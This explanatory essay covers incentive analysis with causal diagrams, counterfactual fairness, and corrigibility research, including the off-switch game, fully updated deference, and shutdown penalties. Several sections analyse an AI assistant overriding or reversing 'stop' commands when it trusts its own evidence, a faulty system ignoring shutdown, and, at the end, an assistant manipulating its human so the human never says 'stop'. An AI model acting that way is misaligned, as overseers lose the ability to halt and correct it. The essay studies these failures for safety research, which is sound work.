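Everitt and colleagues name two limits besides the need for a correct diagram. The arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, so the diagram looks the same whether a human checks every task or hardly ever checks. Diagrams are also poor at representing causal relationships that change with events. Suppose the assistant sometimes hands a task to another department, where a second person gives the commands. The node for the second command could have the value "none" when there is no handover, but the diagram would still need the arrows for every possible case at once, which makes it harder to rule out incentives.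 Carey suggests that probability trees or game trees would describe such situations better, and leaves graphical tests for them to future work.

Even a finding of "no path" can be unreliable when other agents are involved. Carey warns that if another party observes the agent's policy and responds strategically, their policies may influence each other by routes the diagram does not show, and incentives could arise that the test had ruled out. A human overseer may well be such a party. An overseer who finds that the assistant ignores warnings about minor harms might begin to exaggerate them. What "stop" means would then depend on the assistant's policy, but the diagram would have no arrow showing this.

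## The link to counterfactual fairness

The same graphical test applies when a response is unwanted. If the variable is an applicant's race instead of a command, a response incentive means that any system that does its task as well as possible must make decisions that depend on race. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) had already defined this kind of dependence in *Counterfactual Fairness*, which proposed that a decision about a person is fair if its probability would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

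Let A be the sensitive attribute, a its actual value and a′ any other value. For an agent's policy, Everitt and colleagues write the requirement as

P(Dₐ′ = d | paᴰ, a) = P(D = d | paᴰ, a).

The equation must hold for every decision d and for every combination of attribute a and observations paᴰ that can occur. The right-hand side is the probability of decision d for the person as they are, and the left-hand side is its probability for the same person with attribute a′. To calculate the left-hand side, the analyst uses the observations and the actual attribute to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables, sets the attribute to a′, and then follows the consequences through the model to the decision.

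Changing the attribute also changes everything it affects, so the person may end up with a different school, address or exam result. Comparing two real applicants of different races with the same exam result is therefore a different test. Kusner and colleagues also reject the weaker requirement that changing everyone's attribute should leave the average decision unchanged. A system could meet it by discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

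### The theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair towards an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

The theorem is about the whole set of optimal policies, because a single policy can respond to an attribute and still be fair. Suppose a clinic offers each patient a morning or an afternoon appointment, and the two are equally good. The clinic tosses a coin for each patient. On heads, women get mornings and men get afternoons, and on tails the reverse. The policy responds to sex in every case, because with the same toss, a patient of the other sex would have got the other appointment. But the policy is counterfactually fair, because every patient has an even chance of a morning appointment, and that chance would be the same if the patient's sex were different. Sex has no response incentive here, since giving everyone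 a morning appointment is also optimal.

Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which the decision itself, not just its probability, must be the same in both cases. The clinic's policy would fail it. They preferred the weaker definition, partly because they doubted that independent randomness of this kind is unfair. Under the stricter one, a fair policy would be one that doesn't respond, so the theorem would hardly need a proof. The difference also matters for commands, because an assistant that used the clinic's coin to interpret "go" and "stop" would respond to every command but still go half the time, whichever one the human gave.

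### The proof and a missing condition

One half of the proof shows that if the attribute has no response incentive, some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, so the probabilities of its decisions don't change either.

For the other half, suppose some optimal policy is fair. Its decisions may still respond to the attribute, as the clinic's do, so we use it to build an optimal policy whose decisions don't. For each combination of observations, we list the decisions that the fair policy makes with positive probability. Everitt and colleagues argue that changing the attribute cannot change this list, because otherwise some decision would become possible or impossible, and the policy would be unfair. The new policy puts the list in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and always makes the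 first decision. Every decision on the list is optimal because the fair policy is optimal, so the new policy is optimal too. It also makes the same decision whatever the attribute, so the attribute has no response incentive. The clinic's list is "afternoon, morning", so the new policy gives everyone an afternoon appointment.

This argument needs a condition that the theorem does not include. If a person's attribute had been different, the agent might have seen any of several sets of observations, depending on factors it cannot see. Fairness guarantees only that the lists for all these sets, combined, match the original list, so the list for any one set could be shorter.

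For example, suppose a college places students in arts or science, and half of the students are suited to each. It earns 1 for each correct placement. The sensitive attribute is a student's first language, which is determined by their home district. Northerners speak the northern language and southerners speak the southern one. A test shows the college which subject suits each student, but the results go missing for northerners who speak the northern language. The college places those students by tossing a coin.

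The college's policy is both optimal and counterfactually fair. A northerner has an even chance of a place in arts. If their first language had been the southern one, the college would have seen their result, which was equally likely to favour either subject, so their chance would have been the same. A southerner's result arrives whichever language they speak, so their place would not change. Yet every optimal policy responds to language, because the college will misplace some students whenever it lacks their results, and it would have placed them correctly with those results. Language therefore has a response incentive even though one of the optimal policies is fair.

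The proof does work if nothing in the model causes the attribute and if every value of the attribute and of the exogenous variables has positive probability. Anyone whose observations would change from one set to another then has a possible counterpart whose observations would change the other way, so each list must contain the other. Kusner and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason, since they expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected too. If race is protected, for example, the mother's race should be as well. Protecting the home district along with the language would make the college's policy unfair, because a southerner with a known result would have faced a coin toss if they had not come from the south.

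### Predicting grades

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. Its predictor takes each applicant's high school and gender as inputs. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither.

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size. An applicant has attended a good school with probability 0.8 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Applicants from good schools get a grade of 70, and the others get 50. The predictor's utility falls with the square of its error.

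If the predictor has access to the applicant's school, it predicts 70 for good schools and 50 for poor ones, and is always right. It is also counterfactually unfair, because some group 1 applicants from good schools would have gone to poor ones had they belonged to group 2, and the prediction for them would have been 50. No other predictions are optimal, so race has a response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the school. Overall, 60% of applicants went to good schools, so the best single prediction is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. This prediction is fair, but 8 points too low for applicants from good schools and 12 points too high for the rest, so its expected squared error is 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 144 = 96.

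Gender is an input to the predictor in both versions, but it has no response incentive in either. Men and women from the same kind of school get the same grades, so adjusting a prediction for gender could only make it worse. In the diagram, gender is a nonrequisite observation, and the minimal reduction deletes its link to the prediction. A badly trained predictor could still discriminate by gender, but this would not improve its predictions.

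Race can have a response incentive without having value of information, and the reverse is also possible. If the predictor already has the school as an input, adding race doesn't improve its predictions. If it doesn't have the school, race is useful because the average grade is 66 in group 1 and 58 in group 2. Predicting those averages reduces the expected squared error to 80.

| What the predictor sees besides gender | Prediction | Expected squared error | Response incentive on race | Gain from also seeing race |
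|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 70 or 50 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Nothing | 62 | 96 | No | 16 |
| Race | 66 or 58 | 80 | Yes | Already seen |

The predictor that sees only gender is fair, but it would use race if it had access to it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a predictor can gain this access by accident if one of its inputs is correlated with the sensitive attribute. Checking for value of information can reveal this problem before it occurs.

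Kusner and colleagues measured how much accuracy a predictor loses by being fair, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex. A predictor that used all of these inputs had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.873. They believed that race and sex affected every score in the data, so they could not make a predictor fair just by dropping a few inputs. One of their fair predictors used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge and had an error of 0.929. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain and had an error of 0.918. These errors are only modestly higher, by about 5 to 6%, but both predictors are fair only if the causal models behind them are right.

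### Withholding the attribute

Removing race and sex from the law school data but keeping the scores gave an error of 0.894 and did not make the predictions fair. Withholding the attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

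Suppose a driver's taste for red is a score, with one point for being aggressive and one for belonging to a particular racial group, and all four combinations of aggression and group membership are equally common. The risk is 1 for aggressive drivers and 0 for others. The best predictions for an insurer that sees only the score are 0, 0.5 and 1 for scores of 0, 1 and 2. A calm driver from the group then has a predicted risk of 0.5 but would have had a predicted risk of 0 outside the group, so race has a response incentive.

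An insurer that also sees race can subtract the group's point from the score and predict every driver's risk exactly. Changing a driver's race changes both the score and the amount subtracted. These effects cancel, as with the encryption key, so the prediction stays the same. The optimal policy is now fair, and race has no response incentive. The graphical test cannot detect this because there is a path from race through the score to the prediction whether or not the insurer sees race.

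### The same verdict for race and for commands

Because fairness calls for no response incentive and corrigibility calls for one, the same finding gives a different assurance in each case.

| Finding | Sensitive attribute | Command |
|---|---|---|
| The minimal reduction has no path to the decision | At least one optimal policy is fair | At least one optimal policy ignores the command |
| The minimal reduction has a path | All optimal policies may be unfair, depending on the numbers | All optimal policies may respond, depending on the numbers |
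| The model has a response incentive | All optimal policies are unfair, under the condition above | All optimal policies respond, though perhaps not as the human wants |

A designer can learn more from the diagram alone about fairness than about whether an agent will follow commands. If there is no path, the designer knows that some fair policy performs as well as any unfair one. For commands, the designer can only use the diagram to rule designs out.

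Once the numbers are known, the presence of a response incentive is more informative than its absence, because its presence means that every optimal policy is unfair, while its absence guarantees only that at least one is fair. Suppose that the university makes admission decisions instead of predicting grades. Admitting someone from a good school is worth 1, and admitting someone from a poor school is worth 0, the same as rejecting them. Gender has no response incentive, but a policy that admits everyone from good schools and only the women from poor ones is still optimal. The university could remove this unfairness without losing any value by adopting a rule for breaking ties. But it would first have to notice the problem, and the absence of a response incentive might lead it to assume there was none.

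Carey and colleagues think the main benefit of incentive analysis is that it can assess a whole training regime instead of one trained model at a time. This helps in deciding what information a system should receive and what its objective should be. Each trained model still needs its own test, especially when the analysis has found no incentive.

### Legitimate routes and inherited unfairness

Under counterfactual fairness, every causal route from the attribute to the decision is unfair, but critics argue that some are legitimate. In the 1970s, women who applied to the University of California, Berkeley were less likely to be admitted than men. In the simplest causal account, this was only because more of them applied to competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues accept the difference as fair if applicants controlled their choice of course. For such cases, they offer a second definition that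 leaves selected variables at their actual values when the attribute changes. Under Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019), as Carey and colleagues describe it, a decision is likewise unfair only if the attribute affects it along an unfair path.

Under a definition of this kind, the grade predictor can pass. If the university treats the route through schools as legitimate, it leaves the applicant's school unchanged when it changes their race, and the prediction remains 70. Someone who thinks that unequal access to good schools is itself the injustice would reach the opposite verdict from the same diagram. No causal analysis can settle that disagreement, but it can show exactly which arrow the two sides disagree about. Carey and colleagues left a path-specific response incentive to later work. (Designers can apply a similar restriction to an agent's objective, so that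 some of its effects no longer count towards its utility.)

Carey and colleagues also describe a criterion that doesn't require sorting paths by hand. Under this criterion, there is an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. This would clear the predictor that takes schools as input, because race adds no further information, and flag the one that takes race as input directly. But the criterion accepts any route through a variable that makes race redundant, which critics of unequal schooling have no reason to accept.

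Another objection is that a predictor may only be repeating an inequality already in the data. In the example, the true grades differ by 8 points on average between the groups (66 against 58), and so do the predictions of the predictor that uses schools. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), whose work Carey summarises, therefore distinguish introduced unfairness, which exists when predictions differ more between groups than the true outcomes do.

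The choice of objective can introduce unfairness. Suppose the predictor sees race but not school, and scores a point only when it predicts the grade exactly. Its best prediction is the most common grade in each group, which is 70 in group 1 and 50 in group 2. This widens the gap between the groups from 8 points to 20, whereas squared error would have kept it at 8. Race has a response incentive under both objectives, so checking for one would not distinguish them.

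### What data can show

The grade data do not determine what would have happened to any particular applicant. Of the group 1 applicants who went to good schools, between a quarter and a half would still have done so as members of group 2. Of those who went to poor schools, anywhere from none to all would have gone to good schools as members of group 2. The predictor is unfair in every case, but how many applicants it would have treated differently depends on assumptions beyond the data.

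Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally cannot be tested, even with experiments on every variable, and say analysts should treat them as provisional. They add that the simplest fair method, which uses only inputs that the attribute does not affect, requires much weaker assumptions. The graphical test has the same advantage, because withholding the school removes the response incentive no matter which functions connect race, schools and grades.

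It is also unclear what changing someone's race would involve. Kusner and colleagues regard it as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which people can make. For example, experimenters can put a different name on a job application, which changes the race an employer perceives.

These difficulties would matter less if counterfactual fairness amounted to something measurable. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it amounts to demographic parity, which requires only that decisions have the same distribution in each group. They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, their two simple methods also beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

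The first claim holds if nothing in the model causes the attribute:

P(D = d | a) = P(Dₐ′ = d | a) = P(Dₐ′ = d) = P(D = d | a′).

The first step follows from averaging counterfactual fairness over the observations. The other two hold because an attribute with no causes is independent of every other exogenous factor. If the attribute has causes, parity can fail. For example, a predictor that used only the mother's race would be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, but its average predictions could differ between groups.

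Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the converse is false. He shows that, for any predictor with parity, there is a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. Suppose that half of each racial group goes to good schools. Race may have no effect on schooling, or every applicant might have gone to the other kind of school had their race been different. Both cases would produce the same data, and the same results in an experiment that assigned race at random. A predictor that uses the school has parity in both cases but is fair only in the first, because in the second every applicant's prediction would have differed by 20 points.

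The claim of equivalence still appears, for instance in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) gives a more careful result, proving that fairness implies parity in a model of the Berkeley admissions without confounding. In that model, a violation of parity shows that the admissions were counterfactually unfair, but parity alone does not show that they were fair.

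Responses to commands are easier to check than responses to an applicant's race. Engineers can save an assistant's state, change only the command, and run the assistant again with the same random numbers. This shows directly whether its decision would have been different on that occasion. Nobody can run the same test by changing only an applicant's race.

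## When an agent stops responding to commands, or does the opposite

A response incentive on the command does not ensure that the assistant does what it is told. Depending on how often the human is wrong and what the assistant can find out for itself, the optimal policy may be to ignore the command or to do the opposite of what the human commanded.

### How often the human is wrong

So far the human has slipped with probability 0.1. Call this probability e and let it vary. The human says "stop" to a harmless task only by mistake, and to a harmful one only when making no mistake. Compared with halting, working after "stop" therefore adds

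0.9e × 10 − 0.1(1 − e) × 50 = 14e − 5

to expected utility. This is negative when e is below 5/14 (about 0.36), so the assistant then does better to halt. Working after "go" adds

0.9(1 − e) × 10 − 0.1e × 50 = 9 − 14e,

which is positive when e is below 9/14 (about 0.64). The two thresholds divide the error rates into three ranges.

| Error rate | On "go" | On "stop" | Expected utility | Response incentive on the command |
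|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/14 | work | halt | 9 − 14e | Yes |
| Between 5/14 and 9/14 | work | work | 4 | No |
| Above 9/14 | halt | work | 14e − 5 | Yes |

The response incentive disappears in the middle range and returns in the last range, where every optimal policy does the opposite of what the human says. The assistant earns 7.6 with e at 0.9, the same as with e at 0.1, because advice that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as advice that is right that often. Testing for response incentives therefore cannot distinguish the two assistants.

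In the middle range the assistant works on everything because that is the best policy without advice. If a harmful task cost 100 instead of 50, working on everything would average −1, and an assistant that ignored commands would always halt. (This would happen at error rates between 9/19 and 10/19.)

Carelessness alone rarely makes anyone wrong 64% of the time, but a consistent misunderstanding could, such as reading a warning light backwards. A likelier danger is that the assistant is mistaken about the human. If it plans for an error rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.1, it reverses every command and earns −3.6 instead of 7.6. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a similar problem using two models that differ only in how manipulation distorts the human's instruction. An agent that manipulates the human and then decodes the instruction using the wrong model has an expected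 utility of −2/3, while one that follows the instruction without manipulating the human gets 2/3 in both models.

### Obedience

Carey and Everitt define obedience for requests to shut down:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the system has shut down. For the assistant, the condition requires halting with certainty under do(C = stop). The optimal assistant meets this condition when the error rate is below 5/14 and fails it when the rate is above.

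The intervention makes the definition strict. A weaker version, obedience "on distribution", requires only that the system never actually keeps working after receiving a shutdown request. An assistant that always works meets the weaker version if the human never says "stop", but it fails the full version because it would keep working even if the human did.

The definition also refers to the shutdown itself, not the agent's decision to shut down. So an agent that agrees to stop after setting up other agents to carry on its work would not count as obedient.

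This condition concerns only shutdown, so an assistant that halts whatever the human says also satisfies it, without responding to the command. Requiring the assistant to work on "go" and halt on "stop" goes beyond responsiveness, because an assistant can respond to a command without doing what it says.

Disobedience is risky even when the results are good, because those results can depend on the agent being right about what the user wants. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot that can manipulate its user before the user decides whether to end the conversation. One of its policies is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what they request. Under this policy, the chatbot works out what the user really values and shuts down whenever shutting down is better for them. But if the user changes and simply wants the chatbot to do as they ask, the same policy has an expected utility of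 −1, while shutting down would give 0.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about what a human wants can give an agent a reason to leave a decision to that human, even when the agent could decide for itself. In the game, a robot is considering an action with utility U for the human. The robot tries to maximize U but has only a probability distribution for it. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which has utility 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

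Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of utility U. The robot's incentive to wait is what it gains over the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human allows exactly the actions that do no harm. Waiting then lets the robot keep the gains from good actions and avoid the losses from bad ones, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

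If the human in the running example never made mistakes, waiting would earn 9 and acting at once would earn 4, so Δ would be 5. With error rate e, Δ is 5 − 14e, which is positive only when e is below 5/14. The game therefore has the same lower threshold as the running example, but no upper one, because a robot that waits cannot reverse the human's choice.

Waiting is valuable only because the human's choice depends on U. If a random event such as lightning triggered the off switch, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

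The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean 4, and the human is rational. With a standard deviation of 10, waiting is worth about 2.3 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 2, it is worth about 0.02 more. For humans who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction),

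where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs, and a correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they were random. The first term measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the value of the action, multiplied by the robot's uncertainty. The robot waits only if the first term is larger. If it has no uncertainty at all, any chance of a human mistake is enough to stop it waiting. In some cases this seems right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

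Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

The formula assumes normally distributed beliefs, and the model of human error assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, regardless of what it believes or how the human errs. It still assumes that the robot and the human want the same thing, that the human knows what the action is worth, that asking does not itself lower the payoff, and that the game is played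 only once. It also assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### An assistant with its own evidence

Suppose the assistant can see whether the task is harmful. The command is then nonrequisite and has no response incentive, and the assistant earns 9 no matter how often the human makes a mistake. If e is 0.1 again, the assistant's decisions still match the human's commands 90% of the time, although it no longer responds to them.

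Usually the evidence is only partial. Let p be the assistant's own probability that the task is harmful, before it hears the command. Working after "stop" is better than halting if

(1 − p) × 0.1 × 10 > p × 0.9 × 50.

This simplifies to p < 1/46, or about 2.2%. A similar calculation shows that the assistant refuses "go" when p is above 9/14. Between these values it obeys both commands.

An assistant can override "stop" even when its evidence is less reliable than the human's judgment. Suppose one task in ten is harmful, the human is right 90% of the time, and the assistant has a sensor that reports "safe" or "harmful", with errors independent of the human's. If the sensor is right more than 5/6 of the time (about 83%), a "safe" reading brings the probability of harm below 1/46, which is low enough to override "stop". The sensor can be less reliable than the human because the low rate of harmful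 tasks also counts against the human's warning. To override "go", the sensor would have to be right more than 94% of the time. As sensors improve, the assistant therefore begins to disregard "stop" before "go".

If the sensor and the human are each right 90% of the time, the optimal assistant halts only when the human says "stop" and the sensor agrees. It earns 7.96 on average, compared with 7.6 for obeying every command. It carries out harmful tasks nearly twice as often, on 1.9% of occasions instead of 1%, but makes up for this by completing more harmless ones. If the sensor is right more than 94% of the time, the optimal assistant follows the sensor and ignores the command.

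### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, called this the problem of fully updated deference in an article on the website Arbital. An agent that is uncertain about human preferences defers because the human can still tell it something useful. Once it has learned everything it can from people and other sources, it has no further reason to defer and acts on its best guess, even though it may still be quite uncertain and the guess may be wrong. Deference stops being useful to the agent as soon as no command would change which action it thinks best.

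One reply is that a well-informed agent should stop deferring, because its disobedience benefits the human. The assistant that can see harm earns 9 instead of 7.6. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result for a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. The optimal robot follows every order if and only if the human always gives the best one. With any other human, following every order loses some value. They also simulated humans who sometimes gave poor orders, with ten actions to choose from each time. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

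This reply depends on the robot having a good model of what people might want. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out some features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

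They also show that a poor model can make an order impossible to follow. A robot has three actions, which its model describes by the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). It scores each action by multiplying each feature by its estimate of how much the human cares about that feature, then adding the results. The middle action always scores 0, and one of the others scores more unless all three tie, so the robot will never choose the middle action, whatever the human orders. If the middle action is to stop, the robot will not obey an order to stop.

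As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey unconditionally at first and use this period to test its model. In one learning method they study, the robot chooses the preferences that best explain the human's orders, so it should almost always agree with the first order it receives. If it would often have disagreed with orders when considering each one separately, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

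Another reply is that the human may keep an advantage even over a robot that knows their preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot might lack a crucial fact about the world and so choose something the human knows to be disastrous. In the running example, the assistant knows exactly what each outcome is worth and obeys only because it cannot see V. An agent has this reason to obey only as long as the human knows something relevant that it cannot learn elsewhere.

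### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these replies rely on the parts of the system whose failure a shutdown command is meant to guard against. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to infer.) People need a shutdown button most when their other safeguards have failed, and the agent's account of what people value may have failed too.

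In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it assigns both possible outcomes a value above 1. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and the outcome is bad, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No reward in the game exceeds 2, so no orders from the human can make up the loss.

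Adding an option to shut down partway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty system sees no reason to use it. Nor would more information, since the system could know everything the human knows and still prefer the disastrous outcome. But if engineers hard-code the system to shut down on request, the human can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. (It fails if the system can find a route to its goal that avoids the shutdown command.)

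Carey also describes a system that would pass the trial period suggested by Milli and colleagues. The system cannot distinguish between two particular actions, one good and one bad. During the trial, the human repeatedly chooses the good action, and the system predicts every choice correctly because it treats the two actions as the same. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the system would ignore every shutdown command from then on.

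These examples show what a mistake could do, not how likely one is. A system that allowed for a reversed sign might again have reason to follow commands. Carey replies that it would have to allow for every error that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Without such reasoning, he considers the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that stopping the system does not depend on the rest of it being correct.

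### When each side knows something the other does not

Even without any errors, deferring to the human can stop being optimal if the human knows less than in the original off-switch game. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) change the game so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The human is rational, both sides want the same thing, and they can agree on their policies in advance.

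In one example, an assistant has code for deleting the human's files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. Only the human knows which version the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
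|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. Running it is worth an average of −1 on the old version and +2 on the new one, so the human allows it only on the new version, and the average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. A human who knows this policy can infer from the question that the code is new. The average payoff is then 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

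Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. They also show that giving the human more information can make it optimal for the AI to defer less. Consider another version of the example, with three system versions and two kinds of code. If the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. If the human knows the full number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every time.

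Letting the assistant send messages can increase or reduce how often it defers. If it can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. In the first example, it could tell the human which kind of code it has, and the human would choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. But if the set of possible messages is limited, adding just one can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. An engineer who wants the AI to defer can therefore rely on more information to help only when the human ends up with all the relevant information the AI has.

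### Writing the command into the objective

In all of these cases, the agent defers because a command is useful evidence, and it stops deferring when the evidence is no longer worth having. Alternatively, a designer can make the agent's objective depend directly on the command. Suppose the assistant loses k points whenever it works after being told "stop". This adds an arrow C → U to the diagram. No other observation lies on this direct path, so none can block it, and the command remains requisite even if the assistant can see V.

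The diagram then always admits a response incentive on the command, but the assistant has one only if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that can see V gains 10 by working on a harmless task after "stop". If the penalty k is 5, it works anyway. If k is more than 10, it halts regardless of any further evidence, because a task is never worth more than 10. In general, designers need to know the most an agent could gain by disobeying and set the penalty above that.

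With a penalty of more than 10, the assistant that sees V works only when the task is harmless and the human says "go". It earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than it would earn by ignoring the human. If the error rate were 0.5, the difference would be 4.5.

The penalty still gives the agent no reason to obey a command that never occurs, but it makes drills useful. If the human occasionally says "stop" at random, every optimal policy halts, even though the command carries no information about harm.

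Carey and Everitt use the same kind of penalty in a proof, where it is part of the human's own utility. For any disobedient policy, they describe a possible human who minds disobedience so much that shutting down would have been better. The human's preferences may therefore include a wish to be obeyed, but the penalty applies whether or not they include that wish.

The drawback is that the assistant now treats the command as a rule rather than as evidence of what is good. It halts when a child or an intruder says "stop", even if it can tell that the task is harmless and that the speaker doesn't understand what they are doing. The assistant also can't learn from the rule why a human objected. If the penalty is its only reason for halting, it has no reason to avoid a similar task later that nobody has forbidden. Because the penalty makes the assistant prefer hearing "go" to hearing "stop",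 it may also have a reason to influence which command people give.

Someone must also define what counts as stopping. As Carey and Everitt note, this is easy for a simple machine, but abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. If an agent has handed its work to others, switching itself off might not stop that work.

Recent papers disagree about whether deference should rest on uncertainty or on a rule. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* favours a rule and gives deference its own term in the agent's objective, weighted more heavily than the task. In the game with private information, its agent always waits for the human, regardless of which of them knows more or how irrational the human is. But the paper proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent that always waits can still do harm if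 the human fails to say "stop" when they should.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues for keeping the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent's goal is settled if the agent expects that a human veto would neither tell it anything about the goal nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. The possibility of a veto then only lowers the agent's chance of success, so the agent gains if people become less likely to use the veto. This holds even if the goal is to promote human welfare. That goal would rule out killing people, but the agent could still find harmless ways to prevent them from ever using their veto. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to keep the veto, provided that its beliefs are well calibrated and the human is reasonably rational.

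This account suggests another reply to Yudkowsky. An agent with nothing left to learn about human preferences might still doubt its own competence, and a command to stop would then be evidence of a mistake it could not see. Carey's objection applies here too, because the agent must allow for the right kinds of mistake. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how many systems treat their goals as settled, and that nobody has tested whether those systems also treat their own competence as settled.

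## Why responding to commands gives a reason to influence them

In the examples so far, the human usually speaks before the assistant does anything, so the assistant can only respond. Real assistants often act first by asking questions, reporting progress and explaining their plans, any of which can affect whether someone tells them to stop. An assistant that would obey a command to stop may therefore have a reason to prevent the human from giving it.

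### Value of control

Decision analysts ask how much an agent would gain if it could set a variable as it liked. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, X has positive value of control if

max(π) E[U] < max(π, g) E[U under g],

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X that takes the same inputs as the old one.

The command in the original example has value of control. An assistant that could choose the function that determines the human's command would make the human say "stop" to exactly the harmful tasks, and would earn 9 instead of 7.6. The harmfulness of the task also has value of control, since an assistant that could make every task harmless would earn 10. A diagram admits value of control on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. V and C both have such a path.

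The assistant cannot obtain either gain, because it has no influence over V or C. Carey and colleagues criticised an earlier definition of incentives for ignoring whether an agent has such influence. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move would bring that about. They proposed a narrower concept, now called the instrumental control incentive. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, value of control concerns what an agent wants to control, while an instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent be able to control it.

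### An assistant that acts before the command

Suppose the assistant now makes two decisions. D1 comes before the command, and D2, whether to work or halt, comes after it. At D1 the assistant can leave the human alone or sway them, perhaps with a one-sided report. Swaying reduces the payoff by 0.5 and, for simplicity, always works. The objective also changes, so that the command itself affects the payoff. Working after "go" yields 10, halting after "stop" yields s, and disobeying either command yields 0. If the assistant leaves the human alone, they still say "stop" 18% of the time.

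If s is 0, leaving the human alone earns 0.82 × 10 = 8.2 on average, and making sure that they say "go" earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The best plan is therefore to prevent "stop". (When s is exactly 0, halting after "stop" is no better than working, but any s above 0 breaks the tie, and a tiny one hardly changes these totals. The same payoffs describe an assistant that earns 10 whenever it works and that engineers have hard-coded to halt on "stop".)

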